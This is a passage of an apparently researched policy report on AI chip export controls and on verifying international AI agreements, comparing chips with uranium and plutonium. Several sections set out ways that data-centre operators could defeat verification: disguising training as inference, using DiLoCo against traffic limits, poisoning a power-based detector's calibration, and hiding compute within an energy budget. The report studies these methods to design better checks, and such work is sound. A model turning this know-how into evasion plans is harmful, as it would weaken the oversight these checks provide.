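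| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Policy on exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| *Limit in the rule* | *21,000* | *6,500* | |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. The amount of the product it ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment before it leaves. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

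The policy applies only to chips exported from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in a third country, BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of obtaining an H200 in China than in Malaysia.

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and their Gulf neighbours belong to Country Group D:4, one of the lists BIS uses to sort destinations. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, a November 2026 rule restored the licence requirement for advanced chips going to this group. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting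 requirements.

The November 2026 rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports.

### Evidence of diversion

Court cases provide the firmest evidence. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal exports. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 the department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The second case is much larger, but it rests on charges rather than guilty pleas.

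The best-known open investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024 and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. Both departments discussed the case in a public statement, while saying that they do not usually comment on such matters (Department of Justice, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

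Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers to investigate and says the reports about its business are "not supported by verifiable evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports no public charges or court filings by 1 December.

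Chinese universities with military ties have obtained restricted chips, according to 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 reviewed by a Reuters journalist (Baptista 2026, *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*). Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s in October for about $61,500 each. Its cybersecurity school had already rented servers with H200s to adapt AI models, and another of its institutes rented at least 24 older A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Beihang University, which also has close ties to the defence industry, bought four A800s.

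These records are good evidence that the Entity List has not kept restricted chips from organisations on it. They are weaker evidence of smuggling, because they contain little information about where the chips came from. Nvidia could legally sell A800s to many Chinese customers until October 2023, and since January 2026 an H200 could have entered China under a licence for a different buyer. The records also do not establish military use, since Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two H200s for its management school.

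The quantities are also small. The outright purchases that Baptista quantifies total 20 chips, and only six went to the two universities with defence ties. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) relays a CNN report that at least six blacklisted universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips, but the two investigations may overlap.

Estimates of the total are much larger and less certain. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If SemiAnalysis counts power as Epoch AI does, and the chips are about as efficient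 as OpenAI's were at the end of 2025, that is roughly 1.4 million H100 equivalents.

The two estimates cover different periods, so they do not necessarily conflict. Most of this trade is hidden, though, so any total is an inference from incomplete evidence. The court cases prove that smuggling happens on a commercial scale, but they do not show whether the total is closer to 100,000 chips or a million.

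### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can use one in Singapore over the internet. It sends its data and programs to the data centre and gets back a trained model, or a model's answers. The chips never enter China, so a rule that covers only shipments to China does not prevent this.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close the gap on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers after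 the chips arrive. BIS will consider applications case by case.

Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they want to keep serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threat is credible to a company that expects to need newer chips, but weak if the company already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

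The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12 million TPP, in one data centre or in several linked ones. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The training run in the earlier example, which took 29 days on 100,000 chips, would take more than ten years on 758. Staying below the threshold rules out the largest training runs but still allows a good deal of inference. A model with 100 billion weights fits on three H100s, so 758 of them could run about 250 copies. A company might also rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected operators, which would be awkward for training but would work well for inference.

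The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can often do other AI work, so the exemption works only if the data centre's operator knows what its customers are running.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipments. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule appeared. It thinks Chinese developers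 may now train their models in China and use foreign data centres for inference.

Renting can nevertheless give a supplier more control than selling. A data centre operator can cut off a customer at once, but Canada could not take the CIRUS reactor back from India. A government that wanted to set conditions on foreign companies' use of AI computing might therefore prefer them to rent it from an operator it trusts. The risk comes from operators that do not check who their customers are, or that profit from not knowing.

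### Checking where a chip is

The simplest way to check a chip's location is for an inspector to visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with the sales records. Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips. If a tenth of the chips in a large data centre were missing, a sample of 29 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent were missing, inspectors would need a sample of 299 for the same chance. The main drawbacks would be the staff and travel required and the interruptions to the data centre's work.

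A chip could also report its position electronically. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an exchange between a server in Singapore and a chip in Hong Kong would take at least 26 milliseconds.

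A fast reply can prove that a chip is close to the server, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. A disconnected chip does not reply, and someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from another machine. An electronic system would therefore still need inspectors to follow up suspicious cases. Even a perfect system would show only that a chip was in an approved building, not who was using it or for what.

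The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking but is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In November, Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Congress was negotiating the act as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December.

Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the act became law to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The department could choose from a list that includes inspections and electronic location signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports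 that companies' own attestations are another option. These are close to the self-inspection that Canada accepted from India.

Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the sound practical objection that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming could put chips back or hide the evidence that they were gone.

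The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, objected to the tracking requirements in March 2026, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

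The industry also fears losing exports. But three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up approvals and increase sales, Sputnik reported. Both sides have a financial interest in the dispute. A tracking requirement could make governments more willing to approve sales but deter some customers.

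China gave buyers a reason to hesitate in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20 chip and cited American proposals to put tracking into chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or remote off switches. A location check need not give anyone control over a chip, but buyers would have to trust the manufacturer about what else the software could do.

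### Access in return for restraint

The controls described so far mostly withhold chips. In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", which would combine controls with shared benefits. Member states would make three commitments: to regulate the development and use of the most advanced AI at home, to share its benefits widely (including with countries that would otherwise miss out), and to work together to stop non-members from undermining the first two. Their tools would include export controls on chips and cloud computing.

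The CIRUS case supports O'Keefe's idea of attaching conditions to access, if suppliers settle the conditions before they commit themselves. Canada committed itself first. Chip suppliers have an advantage that Canada lacked, because a country that broke its promise would need newer chips to keep up, whereas India could provide its own fuel for CIRUS.

That advantage depends on the suppliers acting together. They failed to do so after India's test, when the Soviet Union replaced some of the supplies Canada had cut off. O'Keefe's group would have fewer rivals, since a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands dominate advanced chipmaking. However, China is developing its own chips and would have less reason to accept conditions as those chips improved.

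Governments may also care more about selling chips than about securing restraint from buyers. Baptista reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling to China would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. The January 2026 rule lets China buy H200s without regulating its own AI developers in return. Its conditions protect American supply and exclude certain users, but they do not require most of the restraint that O'Keefe had in mind.

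Bhabha's old objection was that inspection binds only the countries that need help. O'Keefe's proposal partly answers it by requiring supplier countries to regulate their own companies too. Countries that joined later would still be accepting rules written by their competitors, and would probably want to help write them.

The members would also have to define restraint more precisely than the CIRUS agreements defined "peaceful". A promise to use chips only for civilian purposes would invite the same dispute, since a university can adapt a language model or simulate airflow for civilian or military customers. A limit on the size of training runs would be clearer, but the members would have to check what the chips were computing as well as where they were.

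## How chips differ from uranium and plutonium

Nuclear inspectors check a country's promises largely by measuring its uranium and plutonium. Whether governments could check a limit on AI training in a similar way depends on how closely chips resemble those materials.

### The case for the comparison

Sastry and colleagues make the strongest case for the resemblance in an appendix to their 2024 study of compute. Enriched uranium and advanced chips both come from long, expensive processes that few organisations have mastered. Inspectors can measure the quantity and quality of both, judging uranium by its share of uranium-235 and chips by their operations per watt. Governments could therefore record who makes chips, who buys them and where they end up, as they already do for uranium.

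The appendix also corrects its own comparison, noting that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like the uranium inside it, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. Enrichment changes the uranium, but training changes a model's weights and leaves the chips as they were. Inspectors can count centrifuges to work out how quickly a country could make material for a bomb, but they have to check the uranium to find out what it has made. Counting chips likewise shows the shortest time in which an operator could finish a training run, but not whether the operator has started one.

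| Property | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Detectors can recognise it | None |
| Consumption | Reactors use up their fuel | Computing uses up electricity, not chips |
| Useful life | Half-lives of about 700 million years (uranium-235) and 24,000 years (plutonium-239) | A few years before newer chips make them uncompetitive |
| Number and owners | Hundreds of tonnes of weapons material, nearly all in government hands | The equivalent of more than 13 million H100s sold by Nvidia alone by the end of 2025, mostly to private companies |
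| Suppliers | Between 6 and 59 makers of each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls | A single company at some steps of production |
| Uses | Mainly electricity, ship propulsion, research and weapons | Almost any work that needs large amounts of parallel arithmetic |

Uranium and plutonium emit radiation that inspectors can detect, but chips do not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Shielding can hide highly enriched uranium from detectors, but a chip in a suitcase gives off no radiation for a border guard to detect even without shielding.

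A chip needs only electricity to run, whereas a reactor needs fresh fuel, which gave the United States some leverage over India's Tarapur power station. But a country that stopped buying chips would fall behind within a few years, while plutonium from the 1960s still works in a bomb. Control over new supplies therefore matters more for chips than for bomb material, and control over existing stocks matters less.

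Chips are harder to track because there are so many of them, but each one matters less. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, 1 per cent is enough for about ten bombs. A thief who stole 1 per cent of the chips from a 100,000-chip data centre would have 1,000. The training run in the earlier example, which took the whole cluster 29 days, would take those 1,000 chips almost eight years. Inspectors who cared only about large training runs could therefore tolerate errors that would be unacceptable for plutonium. They would have to be stricter if they also cared about inference, which can run on a handful of chips.

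The range of uses for chips is the hardest difference for inspectors to overcome. Once they have confirmed that a power station used its uranium as fuel, they do not need to know how its customers used the electricity. With chips, they would have to examine the computations, which may involve a company's secrets or a hospital's records.

### Diluting uranium and limiting chips

Operators can turn weapons uranium into power-station fuel by mixing it with uranium that contains much less uranium-235. In a 1993 deal nicknamed Megatons to Megawatts, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enriched to 90 per cent on average, and sell the diluted uranium to the United States. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) reports that Russia had diluted about 400 tonnes by September 2010. It finished in 2013. At Podvig's figure of 20 kilograms per warhead,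 500 tonnes is enough for 25,000 warheads.

One type of Soviet-designed power reactor uses fuel enriched to 4.4 per cent. To make it, operators could mix each tonne of 90 per cent uranium with about 23.2 tonnes of natural uranium:

(1 × 90% + 23.2 × 0.71%) ÷ 24.2 ≈ 4.4%.

An enrichment plant can reverse the dilution. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. If the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 193 units from natural uranium and about 61 from the diluted fuel. Dilution undoes only about a third of the work. It protects against misuse mainly when the buyer has no enrichment plant, or lets inspectors into the one it has.

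An AI chip has no dilute form. The nearest equivalent is a chip that can run models but cannot easily be used in training a large one. Governments or manufacturers might impose this restriction by limiting the chip's connections or memory.

Modest limits on connections do not prevent training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, despite their slower connections.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a much stricter limit, on traffic between servers. In large-scale training, each group of chips works on its own batch of data, then exchanges its calculated weight changes with the other groups. Groups that run a finished model only need to receive questions and send answers. For a model with 671 billion weights, one exchange involves about 1.3 terabytes, or roughly 130 gigabytes a second if it happens every ten seconds.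 A group of 72 chips serving the same model needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, almost 100,000 times less.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their test on two servers with two A100 chips each. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second between the servers. Text, image and video generation stayed under 1 megabyte a second, the limit they proposed.

They then tried to evade it with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, 10 terabytes would take 116 days to transfer, while 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that their limit withstands basic attempts at evasion, including this one, but they consider better methods of this kind the main threat. A strict limit also hinders legitimate work. Loading a 200-gigabyte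 model through it would take more than two days, so the rules would need an exception that operators could not exploit.

A traffic limit is also easier to remove than dilution is to reverse. An operator who controls the network equipment can lift the limit in minutes, whereas re-enriching uranium requires an enrichment plant. A shortage of memory is more permanent because software cannot add memory to a chip. Groq's inference chip, which has 230 megabytes, is therefore closer to diluted uranium. But Groq designed it that way, and no one can turn an H100 into one.

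Even a perfect limit of this kind would separate training from inference, not civilian from military work. Low-enriched uranium is unsuitable for a bomb whoever owns it, but a chip that can only run finished models can still run one for an army, which is how the Pentagon used Claude.

### How hard the nuclear line is

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and that AI has none. A country can generate nuclear electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing used fuel, and the United States has made agreements with nearly 50 countries on roughly this basis. But an AI model that helps chemists design medicines, they argue, could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

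Röhrlich argues that nuclear thresholds result from political, legal and technical negotiation, not from the technology alone. In her account, governments adopted the checks that enough of them would accept, rather than the most foolproof ones.

The reactor cases mostly support Röhrlich over Klyman and Piliero, who say that bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing have "no peaceful purpose". Britain had to reprocess fuel from its civil power stations because it could not store the fuel indefinitely. Russia reprocessed fuel from the Siberian reactors for years after it stopped wanting their plutonium. Podvig counts ten Soviet and Russian civilian ships, nine of them icebreakers, with reactors that used highly enriched uranium, in some cases enriched to 90 per cent. Soviet-designed research reactors had used 11.3 tonnes of uranium enriched to that level by the end of 2009.

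The official threshold for highly enriched uranium, 20 per cent, also does not separate civilian fuel from military fuel. The BN-600, a Soviet power reactor, used fuel enriched to between 17 and 33 per cent, a range that spans the threshold. At Calder Hall, military and civil schedules differed in how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and India used the CIRUS reactor to make material for a bomb without altering the reactor.

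Klyman and Piliero are nevertheless right that physics makes the line between civilian and military nuclear use easier to police. To make a weapon, a country with ordinary reactor fuel has to enrich it further or extract plutonium from it after use, and each step needs equipment that inspectors can look for. Negotiators could argue about where to draw the line because these steps were real obstacles. No comparable obstacle separates a model's helpful answers from its harmful ones.

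A limit on training compute, such as 10²⁶ operations, would also be a negotiated line, but it would probably become outdated sooner than the 20 per cent enrichment boundary. The amount of material needed for a bomb at a given enrichment does not change, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same abilities.

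Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what countries do with AI. They point to the agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea and to give notice of some activities, without limiting each other's ships. A similar agreement could require countries to announce large training runs. It would last longer than a list of banned chips because it does not depend on any particular technology. Countries would still need a way to detect unannounced runs.

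### Whether suppliers can withhold chips

An input is excludable if its suppliers can control who gets it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no excludable input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. The essay describes the nuclear system as essentially "an export cartel", which can work only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere.

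The essay concedes that chips come close to uranium and plutonium for now. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. But the essay predicts that this dominance will be temporary because China has a strong incentive to catch up. Smugglers already get around the controls, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If freely available models are good enough for most military work, countries will also have less reason to compete for the best chips.

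Sastry and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by pointing to the concentration of suppliers in chipmaking. To control a nuclear item, governments have to coordinate policy on at least six manufacturers, and sometimes dozens, whereas for some steps in making chips they need to deal with only one. If that company refuses a buyer, the buyer can't get the newest equipment anywhere else.

AI Frontiers also exaggerates how easily countries can be denied nuclear material. The essay calls plutonium and enriched uranium "specialized minerals", but both are manufactured, and the natural uranium they come from is widespread. India could make its own fuel for the CIRUS reactor, and North Korea could do the same for its reactor at Yongbyon. Nuclear suppliers were most effective at withholding plants and equipment, but this often only delayed a determined country.

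Suppliers of advanced chips probably have more leverage over their customers today than nuclear suppliers did in the 1970s, but they may lose it sooner. The essay accepts that export controls can give a country time. Whether that time justifies the controls' drawbacks depends on how governments use it. They could use it to develop ways of checking what chips are being used for.

### Counting the chips

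*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how well inspectors enforced three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on testing. The strongest system in each group had no known major failures, although some weaker, earlier systems missed serious violations. Baker concludes that checking AI training would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, if governments prepare for it. They would need affordable methods that protect secrets, and a limited inspection system that they could expand later.

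Baker's technical starting point was Yonadav Shavit's research proposal, also published in 2023, that chips log their own activity for inspectors to analyse later. Baker treated the engineering as work still to be done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, reached a similar conclusion about the wider field. It found that governments could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances, but that verifying some would first require large investments in equipment.

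Chip counts are the most mature part of such a system. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes inspector visits as established but invasive. Video inspections are less invasive once the equipment is in place. A newer idea is for inspectors to pick specific chips at random and ask owners to send them back at short notice. An owner who had passed those chips to someone else could not produce them.

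*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests watching a data centre's gates as well, so that no one can move chips in or out unnoticed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar monitoring in a 1991 arms treaty. The paper estimates that countries could have such monitoring working at data centres within two years.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could begin physical inspections now, but these take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, which would include destructive tests on hardware samples and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

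### What the power supply reveals

A chip's electricity use gives some evidence of whether it is doing training or inference. Each training step ends with an update to the model's weights, which draws less power than the rest of the step and so causes a brief dip in power use that inference does not. In a large cluster, the chips also pause together to exchange results, which makes the whole site's power use rise and fall about once a second.

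Four groups of researchers used these patterns in 2026 to look for training that an operator might want to hide:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and taught a program to recognise training from examples.
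- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but recorded only permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of an entire site.

| Sensor | Tested on | Main result | Against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
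| Readings built into the chip | Nine Nvidia models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Probe, with examples of training | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Probe, with recordings of permitted work | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9%, if the recordings are sound |
| Site power meter | Simulation only | At least 96% of training runs detected | 87% of runs detected over a day |

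These are good results for such early methods, but none of the researchers tested a working data centre with thousands of chips. Kimpson's test model had only 168 million weights, hundreds of times fewer than a large commercial model.

The first two methods were least reliable when the operator ran a little low-rank adaptation between long stretches of inference. This form of training updates a small set of added weights and leaves the rest alone. The four ways of disguising training that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. In the site-meter study, the most effective disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train small models to the same standard. A developer in a race might find the delay or extra compute unacceptable, but a government that wanted one secret model might accept it.

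An operator could also attack the sensor. The chip's built-in readings pass through software that the operator controls, so they are reliable only with tamper-resistant hardware that does not yet exist. Inspectors could avoid this problem by using their own probes, but they would have to fit one to each chip they wanted to monitor.

Kimpson found a further weakness in the method that relies on recordings of permitted work. Its alarm was set to ignore the most unusual 5 per cent of the 340 five-second samples used to calibrate it. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training, just over 5 per cent of the new total, the alarm stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether. It also did not go off during permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. To cause this, an operator would need to run only 90 seconds of training while the inspectors were recording.

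### How much work an operator could hide

Detecting the type of work is easier than measuring how much of it there is. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked how much hidden computing an operator could add without making a site's total energy use look suspicious. The answer depends on how much the energy cost of an operation can vary, since some number formats and chip settings use far less than others. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the limit set by energy is

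hidden work = *h* × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) ÷ *r*ₕ,

as a share of the machine's full capacity. Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the most and least energy that an operation of declared work might need, and *r*ₕ is the energy for each hidden operation.

Suppose that an operator declares work that takes up half a machine's capacity. Inspectors know only that each operation needs between 1 and 1.4 units of energy. If the operator does the declared work at the lowest cost, and hidden operations cost 0.8 units each, the savings pay for hidden work equal to

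0.5 × (1.4 − 1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.25,

or a quarter of the machine's capacity, while the meter shows nothing unusual.

For Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated a worst-case limit on hidden work of 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The limit can exceed the full declared capacity because hidden work can use a faster number format. It assumes that every factor favours the operator at once, which may not be achievable, but a schedule they tested could hide at least 0.41 times the declared capacity.

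If that figure held for the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, the operator could hide about 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, enough for the entire example training run. The limit fell to 0.059 under much stricter conditions, including the right to re-run the declared work at known chip settings, so hiding the same run would take about 200 days. A power meter is therefore much more useful to inspectors who can also check the declared work.

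### Records of what the chips did

To re-run work, inspectors need a reliable record of it. Network taps could provide one by copying the data that passes along a cable. Operators would not want inspectors to read that data, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that gives inspectors only hashes. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a piece of data. It does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different hash.

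The device would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. Inspectors would later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would re-run the work. If one record in a thousand were false, inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one in 3,200 checks. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device would make it hard for an operator to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it could not stop the work itself.

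Taps between the chips would reveal more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which Baker and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND, considers this option. At 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors would have to either process the data immediately or keep only random samples.

When the work is re-run as a check, the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order. A mismatch therefore does not prove that the operator lied. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to replay a model's answers with the same random choices and detect even subtle changes to its configuration. Its tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

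Engineers have begun to put these parts together. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published in summer 2026, describes the company's pilot system, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. Amodo reported no results from either project, so it is unclear whether the complete system can withstand a determined operator.

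### Auditors inside AI companies

Auditors could start sooner because they need less new equipment. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for slowing advanced AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the companies wanted neutral rules that bound them all at once, since any company that slowed alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals.

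AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could give auditors broad access to their main AI companies instead of waiting for cheat-proof technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes reviewing the algorithms that companies use for training on monitored chips, to confirm that each algorithm was already known or has no bearing on advanced AI. Software could do this review to protect the companies' secrets.

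Auditors could also check how a company divides its chips between kinds of work. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they share openly. Power readings could not show whether chips were running safety research or other experiments. An auditor who could read the code, examine the scheduling logs and question staff would be much more likely to find out, though a company could still falsify its logs or hide a project.

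The main obstacle to auditing is secrecy, especially if the auditors come from a rival country. According to Lawfare, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a partial solution. They all inspected a piece of code, then ran it on private data that they did not have to show one another. This method can protect the data when the parties agree on a question in advance, but it is less suited to an open-ended investigation, in which auditors do not yet know what to ask.

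All these methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. Baker notes that the IAEA's earlier system focused on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

A large data centre would be hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would need about 110 megawatts at the ratio of power to computing in OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. That demand would show up in electricity records and probably in satellite images of the site. But the American rule on remote access begins to apply at 758 H100s, which would need less than one megawatt, about as much as a large office building. Consumer graphics cards are even harder to track, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, excludes them.

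## How training runs and trained models differ from bomb production

A government that could find every large data centre would still have to decide how large a training run must be to warrant concern. The equivalent threshold for plutonium has barely changed since 1945, but the one for AI changes every year because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Copying a trained model also costs almost nothing.

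### A requirement that keeps falling

Physics determines how much plutonium a given bomb design needs. The Nagasaki design took about 6 kilograms in 1945 and would take the same today. If the amount needed for a bomb had fallen tenfold a year, it would have been 6 grams by 1948. Better designs can use less plutonium, but there is a minimum.

A fall of that size is plausible for AI. Researchers estimate the rate by looking for new models that match older ones with less training compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviews their results in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Most central estimates are between threefold and twentyfold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

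The estimates vary widely because companies seldom publish how much compute they use, and a few odd cases can distort the results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the improvement would be 244 million-fold. More careful methods still produce different results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a sixfold yearly improvement with its main method and about tenfold from direct comparisons between models. The highest estimate from these methods is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures progress in matching an ability that another model has already reached. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how governments could halt AI development.

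Much of the reduction in compute seems to come from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

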